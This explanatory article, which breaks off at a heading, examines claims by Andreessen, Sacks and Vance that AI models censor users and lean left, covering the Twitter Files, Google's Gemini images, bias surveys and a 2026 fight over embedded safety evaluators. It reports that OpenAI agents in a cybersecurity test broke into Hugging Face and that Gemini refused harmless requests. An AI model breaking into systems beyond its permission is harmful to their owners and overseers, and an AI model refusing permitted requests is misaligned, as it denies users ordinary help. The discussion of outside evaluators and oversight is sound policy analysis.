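# Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and JD Vance on censorship and political bias in AI

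## The three speakers and the events they argue from

Since 2023, some US technology investors and Republican politicians have argued that AI companies build their products to censor users and spread left-wing opinion. They mainly criticize large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They often call these models "woke AI", by which they mean AI that puts progressive views on race, sex and politics ahead of accuracy.

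Three men have made the best-known versions of the argument. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that safety rules for AI lead to censorship. David Sacks, another investor, attacked "woke" and later "Orwellian" AI before, during and after his time as a White House adviser. Vice President JD Vance made the complaint to an international audience in Paris in February 2025. That July, the Trump administration began to demand ideologically neutral models for federal use. Supporters of the argument often point to a dispute over moderation at Twitter, which preceded Andreessen's essay, and another over images that Google's Gemini generated in February 2024.

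### Andreessen, Sacks and Vance

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.2 billion. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that now manages more than $100 billion. For most of his career he backed Democrats, from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In the summer of 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump, and he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump campaign groups, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* in The Free Press, an outlet in which he was an early investor. He told his interviewer that the Biden administration had held the technology industry in "seething contempt". He also credited the political theorist James Burnham, who argued in the 1940s that a class of expert managers comes to run modern societies whatever their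 official ideology. Andreessen voices a similar suspicion of experts when he talks about the people who write rules for AI.

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace software company Yammer and in 2017 co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast with a large following among startup founders. He was already criticizing progressive politics by 1995, when he and Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, a book against political correctness at Stanford. He still gave money to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, but in 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump. On 5 December 2024 Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar", a new position, as Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported. Trump said at the time that Sacks would "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship".

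The post was part-time, and Nover noted in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* that Sacks would stay at Craft Ventures. He served as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days, and The Daily Signal reported in March 2026 that he had used them all. On 25 March the White House confirmed him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and named Andreessen a member. Trump's order of early 2025 had previewed the co-chair's role, as Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI.

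Vance wrote the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* and worked in venture capital before Ohio elected him to the Senate in 2022. Andreessen invested in Narya Capital, Vance's Ohio venture fund, and Sacks sponsored a fundraiser for Vance's Senate campaign. Vance has been vice president since January 2025.

The three have overlapped a good deal in office. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, describes the launch as a live podcast with Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts on stage and Vance among the guests.

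Journalists call this group the "tech right". It consists of technology founders and investors who moved to the American right, or openly joined it, in the 2020s. It has no membership or agreed programme, and other people around Trump distrust it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has lobbied against Sacks's policies and wants AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence.

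### What Andreessen and Sacks own

Both investors have a lot of money in AI. Andreessen Horowitz has backed many AI companies, including the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, promised to support or oppose politicians of either party according to how they treat startups. They warned of regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that new competitors cannot afford to meet. Their firm has since lobbied for federal action against state AI laws, and it is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a campaign network that has raised more than $140 million to promote policies friendly to the AI industry.

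Sacks sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI when he entered government. He and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by the radio network NPR that Michigan Public republished. These include the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, both listed in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group hostile to Sacks. The White House gave him ethics waivers that allowed him to work on policy affecting these companies. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" in an interview with NPR. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the Office of Government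 Ethics had approved the waivers, and that the job had cost him money.

None of this makes the complaint about bias false, but it is relevant to the remedy. If legislators come to see AI regulation as a threat to free speech, they will probably pass less of it, and the companies in both men's portfolios stand to gain.

### The Twitter Files

"Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the teams and rules that decide what content a platform, or now a model, allows. Conservatives had complained for years that Twitter's team silenced them. Musk bought the company in October 2022. Between December 2022 and March 2023, he gave internal emails, chat logs and screenshots to a handful of journalists, beginning with Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss. They published the material in instalments as the Twitter Files.

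The best-known instalment concerned a *New York Post* story of October 2020 about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. Twitter suppressed the story under its rule against hacked material while its staff argued over whether the rule applied. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, reversed the decision within days and called it a mistake. Weiss then published screenshots of "visibility filtering", a set of internal tags Twitter used to reduce an account's reach without telling its owner. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk's account was tagged "Do Not Amplify", and that of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed COVID-19 lockdowns, was on a "Trends Blacklist". Later instalments covered the suspension of Trump's account in January 2021, which senior staff pushed through after colleagues had found no incitement in his last two posts. They also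 covered the FBI's habit of reporting accounts to Twitter, including some small ones that were apparently joking.

People still disagree about what to conclude from this. Musk said that Twitter had acted on government orders. Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision, and in June 2023 Twitter's own lawyers, by then working for Musk, denied in court that the files showed coercion. Trump's White House and other Republicans had also asked Twitter to remove content. Taibbi thought that Twitter honoured requests from both parties but that its overwhelmingly left-wing workforce tilted the results. Weiss never said how many accounts Twitter had filtered or what their politics were, and an earlier internal study had found that the platform's algorithms favoured the political right.

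The courts did not settle whether officials may informally press private companies to change what speech they carry, a practice lawyers call "jawboning." In the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, a district court and an appeals court found that federal agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by doing this. The Supreme Court threw out the resulting injunction in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, and it did not rule on whether the pressure was lawful. Three justices dissented, calling the pressure coercion.

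The files are good evidence that a few employees made large decisions about political speech under vague rules. They are much weaker evidence that Twitter treated the right worse overall, because nobody published the counts that would show it. Andreessen extends the worry to AI. In his interview with The Free Press, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than the social media kind. The comparison is imperfect. When a moderator removes a post, its author can produce the original and complain, but a chatbot's answer has no original, so a critic has to work out what the model would have written under different training.

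### How a political slant gets into a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and opinion can enter at each of them. First the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It picks up whatever is common there. If the collection holds far more journalism and academic writing than talk radio, the model's default way of discussing abortion or policing will sound more like a newspaper, though nobody asked for that. (Developers do choose which sites to include, so this stage is not free of decisions.)

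Next comes fine-tuning, further training that shapes how the model answers. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to give every answer a score, *s*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer the more progressive of two answers about immigration. The gap in scores is only about 0.4, but training rewards the higher score every time the question comes up. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give the more progressive answer nearly every time.

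Fine-tuning can also use written rules, such as a guidebook for the company's raters or a list of principles that another model uses to grade answers. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message, also puts preferences in writing. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and users often never see it. Finally, a separate filter may check the model's output and block it. Filters cannot make a model argue for anything, but they can block its answers on subjects that one side cares about.

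Researchers use "alignment" to mean the effort to make an AI system act on intended goals or values. The term covers much more than politics, including whether a system obeys its operators at all. Andreessen uses it mainly for limits on what models may say.

A slant that somebody wrote into a model needs a different response from one that nobody chose. An engineer can find and delete a sentence in a system prompt, and the company can fairly be blamed for it. A slant that comes from millions of web pages or from the tastes of raters has no single author, and removing it means measuring and retraining the model. Users see the same answer in both cases. Outsiders can test a model's answers to establish that it leans, but to learn why, they need the rules, the prompt or an admission from the company, such as the one Google made in February 2024.

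### Google's Gemini images

Early that month Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Users soon posted images with obvious historical errors. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentioned Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to draw white people. Google turned off the generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Search, published an explanation.

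Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a user who asked for a white veterinarian with a dog should have got an image that matched the request.

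Google had the most to lose, but in this account it concedes that its staff deliberately adjusted the product with diversity in mind and that the adjustment overrode historical fact. Nobody at Google seems to have wanted images of Black Nazi soldiers, which do little for any progressive cause, and the staff had not foreseen that the adjustment would produce such results. Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant extra training, hidden additions to users' requests or both, so outsiders could not tell where the instruction was. He also stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine and its underlying AI models, and he wrote that Google had built the image feature on a model called Imagen 2. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots answer political questions in text.

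Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was blunter in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and called this completely unacceptable. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a stricter launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures before the public does. Google began letting users generate images of people again in late August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying users had access.

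The pictures appeared eight months after Andreessen's essay, so they cannot have prompted it. They were the first vivid example from AI itself for people who already shared his view.

### Main events, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 | Taibbi, Weiss and others publish the Twitter Files. |
| June 2023 | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World". |
| February 2024 | Google pauses Gemini's images of people. |
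| June 2024 | The Supreme Court decides *Murthy v. Missouri* on standing. |
| 5 December 2024 | Trump names Sacks AI and crypto czar. |
| January 2025 | Trump and Vance take office; Trump revokes the Biden administration's order on AI safety. |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris. |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. |
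| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. |
| March 2026 | Sacks's term as czar ends; he continues as co-chair of the science council, and Andreessen joins it. |
| 29 September 2026 | Leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work. |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar. |

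## Andreessen's argument that AI safety rules lead to censorship

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on his firm's website on 6 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that AI will improve almost everything people do, then responds to five fears about it: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, deepen inequality and help bad people do harm. He makes the argument about censorship in his response to the second fear, under the heading "AI Risk #2".

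The people he has in mind there worry that AI will spread hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, does not try to show that such output would be harmless. He objects to the people who would decide what counts as harmful. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Aligning an AI with "human values" means aligning it with the values of some particular people.
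2. The governments and activists who pressed social media companies to suppress speech are now turning to AI.
3. Every platform needs some limits, because every country bans some content and nearly every society rejects incitement to violence.
4. Once a system of limits exists, pressure groups and officials demand more, and it keeps growing.
5. The people who favour these limits come from a narrow group, the American coastal elite.
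6. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so limits on it will matter far more than limits on social media.

Andreessen concludes that readers should not let the "thought police" suppress AI. He has just accepted some limits, so he cannot be opposing all of them, and his argument depends mostly on the claim that limits keep growing. If a short list of rules could stay short, his concession would allow for one.

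### Whose values, and what "alignment" means

"Whose human values?" is a fair question to put to any AI company, because the preferences of raters and rule-writers do affect the model's answers. But a model without safety rules still picks up an outlook from its training text, so deleting the rules would only let other people, or whatever happens to be on the web, determine the model's values. The question is a good reason to make companies publish their rules and to want several models to choose from, but not a reason to have fewer rules.

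Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at Baylor University who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen is selectively sceptical. Andreessen puts "harm" in quotation marks when other people want AI to avoid it, but he promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" and "infinitely helpful" AI tutor without asking whose idea of help it will follow. A critique in WIRED similarly argued that the AI coaches in the essay could not improve anyone if they had no values.

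Andreessen also writes that people who feared extinction used to call their subject "AI safety", and that the newer term "AI alignment" belongs to people worried about social harms. This history is mostly wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was writing about "value alignment" in 2014 with very powerful machines in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on extinction risk, used "alignment" in the same sense that year. Andreessen's own passage links to a page on aligning AI with human values from the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its warnings about catastrophe. An investor's reply to the essay, Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, also treats alignment as the problem of making a powerful AI's goals match ours.

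Andreessen was right that the use of "alignment" had spread. By 2022 AI companies were also using the word for the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Because it still also meant keeping an AI under human control, a reader could easily mistake an attack on this fine-tuning for an attack on efforts to control AI. Andreessen mentions that the earlier safety researchers disliked the change, and that some had proposed the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" for their concern.

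### Do limits always grow?

Andreessen writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He starts from rules almost nobody would oppose, such as a ban on one hurtful word or on a false report that the Pope has died. Such a rule might lead to others because a company needs a written policy, staff and a way to receive complaints to enforce it. Officials and campaigners who want other things removed can then send their requests to the same staff and cite the first rule as a precedent.

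Social media up to about 2021 fits this account fairly well. Platforms that had begun with rules on spam and violence went on to police claims about vaccines and elections. The account does not fit the years since, when some platforms loosened their rules. Twitter, now X, dropped many of its restrictions under Musk and let Trump back. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on what users may say about immigration and gender. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs in trust and safety teams at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and suggests that the industry's investment in moderation peaked between Trump's first election and the start of Biden's presidency.

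Andreessen had allowed for "certain exceptions", linking to Twitter and the newsletter service Substack, but Meta is too large to count as another. A weaker claim still holds: limits on speech tend to grow until someone with power cuts them. Twitter loosened its rules after a $44 billion purchase and Meta did so two months after an election, and users who disliked the old rules could not have counted on either event.

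The Trump administration has also used government pressure. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreigners who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or research on misinformation. A federal court ruled against the policy in July 2026, according to the *trust & safety* page of the technology blog Techdirt. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog, argues that only governments, or people working at their direction, can censor protected speech, and that a private company is just choosing what to carry. By that definition, much of what Andreessen complains about is not censorship. His worry can still be restated without the word, as a concern that a few companies could narrow what most people read even if no official pressured them.

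Andreessen had little evidence from AI itself when he wrote. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Google's Gemini later became more cautious than the company intended, which is a partial example, but Raghavan did not mention demands from activists or officials when he explained what had happened.

Jacobs made a simpler objection with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, meaning that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. He wrote that if the chance of officials stretching a rule were enough to condemn it, "we could have no laws at all." Andreessen could answer that courts and elections restrain laws but not a company's content policy. That would be a good argument for appeals and published rules, neither of which he discusses.

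### *Murthy v. Missouri* and government pressure

Andreessen blames governments as well as activists. He calls some of their conduct "nakedly felony crimes" and links to two federal laws against violating civil rights. The main legal test of whether officials had overstepped was *Murthy v. Missouri*, a civil case that could not decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In it, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections.

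In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that no plaintiff had shown both that pressure from a particular official had led a particular platform to restrict that plaintiff's posts and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had started to tighten their COVID-19 rules before many of their contacts with officials. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff, the Louisiana activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to sue.

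A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. The principle is therefore fairly clear, but proving a case is hard. The Missouri case went back to the district court, where in November 2024 the judge allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence of standing. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered federal officials to take no part in unconstitutional limits on Americans' speech.

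A similar suit over AI would be harder to win, because a chatbot user has no deleted post to show the court. Courts are unlikely to settle this part of Andreessen's argument soon.

### Who wants the limits

Andreessen asserts that the supporters of "trust and safety" and of "AI alignment" are much the same people. Jacobs thought they clearly were not, and gave the example of Yudkowsky, who "ain't exactly woke" but whose call for a halt to AI development Andreessen treats as typical of AI's critics. Andreessen's own remark that the older safety researchers resented the new usage also implies that there are two groups with different aims.

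Andreessen's point about geography and class is stronger. Most of the people who write rules for American models work for a few companies, many of them in and around San Francisco. But so do the people who would build the models without such rules, and Andreessen has spent his career among them. Elsewhere in the essay, he borrows a distinction from the economics of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "Bootleggers", who profit from one. He suspects anyone paid to warn about AI of being a Bootlegger, but he does not apply the test to himself, although he is a venture capitalist who stands to gain from lighter rules.

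### AI as a "control layer"

In December 2024 Andreessen described the "control layer" more fully to The Free Press. Hot Air (2024), a conservative blog, quoted him as saying that people would deal with AI whenever they dealt with health care, schools or the government. Bias in a model could then affect a patient's treatment or a family's benefits, whereas a Twitter moderator could only affect what people read. This premise has held up better than his others, because AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and governments buy them.

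It does not obviously support his conclusion. The more a hospital relies on a model, the more it matters that somebody has checked the model for dangerous errors, and a requirement to do so is a safety rule. Jacobs complained that Andreessen never answers the question in his heading, whether AI will harm society, and attributed this to Andreessen's lack of interest in social harm.

High stakes also matter less if there are several control layers. Patients who distrust one search engine can use another, but they can't switch AI suppliers if their hospital has a contract with only one. Andreessen's later replies depend a good deal on competition between control layers.

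### How Andreessen answered his critics

A few weeks after the essay, Andreessen gave a long interview to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and said he mostly agreed with Andreessen. In *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen says engineers handle risk by building a thing, testing it, finding out what can go wrong and working out how to contain it. He rejects the precautionary principle, which he defines as making developers prove a technology harmless before they release it. He also places himself with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision", whose followers distrust sweeping predictions and prefer to move a step at a time.

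Andreessen was talking mainly about extinction there, but his method applies equally well to speech, and it is hard to reconcile with the essay. A company that tests a chatbot, finds that it encourages suicidal users and trains it to stop is doing what he recommends. His claim that every system of limits must grow without end is also a sweeping prediction, and someone who holds the constrained vision should wait to see which limits grow.

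In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a 2023 podcast with a partner at his firm, Andreessen argued that the free market should decide the future of AI. In 2024 he applied this to speech, arguing that a company may set whatever rules it likes for its own models as long as it has competitors. This gives a way to tell acceptable limits from dangerous ones, which the essay lacked. It also narrows the danger from safety rules in general to rules that every company must follow, whether a government imposes them or the companies agree on them. Someone who accepts this argument could still want each company to have a large safety team.

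By contrast, Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 listed "trust and safety" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected that the list also included "tech ethics" and "risk management", while witnesses in the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were describing what happens without them.

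By December 2024 Andreessen was claiming that AI companies had intended censorship from the start, and that it was far more dangerous than censorship on social media. The first claim conflates planning limits with planning to favour one party. Developers certainly planned limits from the start, for instance on instructions for making weapons. Showing that they also planned to favour one party would require internal documents like those Musk released from Twitter, and Andreessen did not produce any.

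### Sacks on outside evaluators

Sacks revived the argument in September 2026, in a dispute over who should inspect AI companies. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of several leading companies then called for independent evaluators to work inside AI firms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories on how this should work.

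The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set five conditions:

- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should take in several organizations with different views and expertise.
- Evaluators should be free to publish, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material.
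- Companies must not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

Sacks posted a link to the letter the same day. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) wrote that after the "panics" over Russian interference and COVID-19, social media companies hired teams to silence conservatives with help from left-wing campaign groups. He said the plan now was to put "unfireable EA minders" into every AI company. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Sacks predicted that control would be "far more comprehensive, but also more subtle" than before, and that whenever the evaluators failed to get their way, they would tell the press that the company was endangering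 humanity.

"Unfireable" is an exaggeration, but the signatories do want evaluators whom a company cannot easily punish. An auditor is not much use if the client can dismiss them for bad news, and accountants work under similar protections. None of the five conditions lets an evaluator block a release or change a model's answers. The evaluators' power would come from access and publicity. Sacks is right that publicity can influence a company, and his own posts can have the same effect.

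His comparison with content moderation is weaker. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for giving outside evaluators access. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, and Apollo argues that this could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself. Still, stopping an agent from breaking into another company's computers does not require anyone to take a side on immigration. The boundary between safety testing and content moderation is less clear when tests concern what a chatbot tells people, as in the research group Transluce's mental-health evaluation, an early use of the forum's standard.

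The charge about effective altruism has some support. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead outside investigator of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The investigator's work involved METR, an independent testing group. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the boards, staff and donors of the forum's members and found the same few names recurring, with some exceptions. He argued that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the evaluators.

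Bak-Coleman and Sacks start from similar facts, but Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators may be too close to the industry to restrain it, while Sacks thinks they will restrain it too much. Both could be partly right about different organizations. The signatories are a broader group than either account suggests. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, who has forecast superintelligence within years, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts such forecasts, as well as a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The signatories welcome calls for outside evaluators from company heads including Musk, whom Sacks credits with exposing Twitter.

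Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and he preferred disciplining developers through product liability rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would keep evaluators out of AI companies, but it might not make chatbots any freer, because a company that can lose a lawsuit over an answer has a strong reason to make its model refuse the question.

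Outside inspection still went ahead, in a milder form. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that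 they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An administration that Sacks still advises had asked AI companies for both safety teams and outside inspectors. The White House said the controls should monitor "the alignment of models" to keep models out of computer systems they should not enter.

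## Sacks on "woke AI" and "Orwellian AI"

Andreessen mostly predicted where rules on AI would lead, while Sacks makes claims about how existing models behave and what particular laws require, which are easier to check. In 2023 and 2024, Sacks complained on *All-In* and X about ChatGPT and then Gemini. In December 2024, about a week after Trump chose him as czar, he shared a clip of Andreessen calling AI censorship "100 percent intentional". He added "Make Orwell Fiction Again", according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship.

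### What Sacks means by the two terms

As czar, Sacks at first used "woke AI" mainly to attack state laws. On 3 October 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he argued that a Colorado law would make developers build a "DEI layer" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models. He predicted "the return of woke AI at the state level".

A month later he told Andreessen and Horowitz, on their firm's podcast, that "woke AI" was an "insufficient" term because it "somehow trivializes" the problem. He preferred "Orwellian AI". By this he meant AI that lies to its users, twists its answers and "rewrites history in real time" to suit the people in power (quoted in DeSoto, *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*).

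Sacks kept making both complaints after leaving the post. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Sacks replied that conservatives should fear "Central Government AI", which "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality", according to ANI's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026). In July he wrote on X about "woke lobotomized models".

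Sacks uses these terms for four different problems:

- A chatbot refuses a harmless request, or answers it with a moral lecture.
- It favours one side on questions that turn on values, such as abortion.
- It gives false information, such as a picture of a black George Washington.
- A government controls what it may tell people.

Each of these problems can occur without the others. A model that refuses every question about abortion is annoying but favours neither side. A model can favour one side without saying anything false, by putting that side's best facts first. Gemini's pictures were false, but Google did not make them on an official's orders.

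Only government control closely resembles Orwell's *1984*, in which a ministry rewrites old newspapers. Sacks's own definition also describes government control, which is awkward for him because the people in power in November 2025 were Trump, Vance and Sacks himself, and few critics thought ChatGPT was lying on their behalf. The Biden administration, which he might have meant, had left office. If he meant the executives who run AI companies, his complaint was about private companies, and the term "woke AI" already covered that.

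Sacks bases his case against woke AI on three premises: that models lean left, that their developers intend this, and that state laws will force developers to make models lean left.

### Do models lean left?

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested this by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgements of their slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, Stanford GSB reported. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral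 and OpenAI's the most slanted.

An accurate answer can still seem slanted to someone who disputes the facts, as when a person who doubts that people are warming the climate sees it as left-wing. But most of the 30 topics concerned values rather than facts, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Many Democrats also saw the slant, and they had no obvious reason to invent it.

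Other researchers ask models the questions that pollsters ask voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 questions from a large US election survey and reduced the answers to one left-right scale. xAI's Grok models scored as the most conservative on average, and models from nonprofits leaned more Democratic than those from companies. The scale accounted for only 32% of the variation in people's answers, so a model's position on it is a rough guide to its views on any one issue.

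Poll questions are also unreliable when a machine answers them. Suppose a model picks whichever of two options comes first 80% of the time. It will look firmly progressive or firmly conservative depending on the order, even though it picks each answer 50% of the time across both orders. This happens in practice. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a 2024 finding that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random once the order of the options is corrected for. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, also got different results in different languages when they gave models a German quiz that matches voters with parties. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided the option-order problem by letting models write ordinary answers, though their results then depended on who judged the answers.

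AI companies have published their own tests, with more flattering results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a test that used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions the tested model presented as its own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. But most of those users were not asking about politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in the political answers.

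A month later Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, such as requests for essays defending and attacking the same policy. A model scored well if it put equal effort into both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used one of its own models as the grader, although its own product did not rank first. High scores are compatible with the Westwood findings, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when a user asks what to think about gun control.

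*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) found that closed models, which only their developers can run, scored as markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. The paper also tested how models classify the slant of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a committed left-winger would be more likely to find them right-wing. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A model's score on a political questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles political material in practice.

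The first premise is probably true of 2025 models, at least by the standards of American voters. Companies have released several generations of models since then, and new training can change a model's political lean, so these figures may not apply to late-2026 models.

### Did the developers intend it?

In the clip Sacks shared, Andreessen argued that large groups of people at AI companies decide on political policies, write them down and build them into the models. Companies do write rules for their models, but Andreessen gave no example of one that told a model to favour one party.

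Musk's experience at xAI is a problem for the theory. He founded the company partly to offer an alternative to models he considered woke. When users complained in December 2023 that the first version of Grok gave progressive answers, he blamed "woke nonsense" in the internet text it was trained on. Musk had not asked for this lean, whatever its cause. Competing companies with different owners train on much of the same text, which would explain why so many of their models lean the same way.

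Training text is probably only part of the cause. Researchers who compared models before and after fine-tuning found that it generally made the models more liberal. This partly supports Sacks, because companies control fine-tuning, but it does not show that they wanted the result. Raters who prefer answers that are polite, cautious and sympathetic to vulnerable people may push a model to the left without thinking about politics.

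A company is still responsible for a political lean it didn't plan if it knows about the lean, has an easy way to reduce it and does nothing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short instruction to be neutral made models' answers more ambivalent and led users to see them as less slanted. Republicans then became modestly more interested in using the models. Sacks would have a stronger argument if he accused companies of neglecting bias rather than planning it, because he could support a charge of neglect with published tests.

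### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

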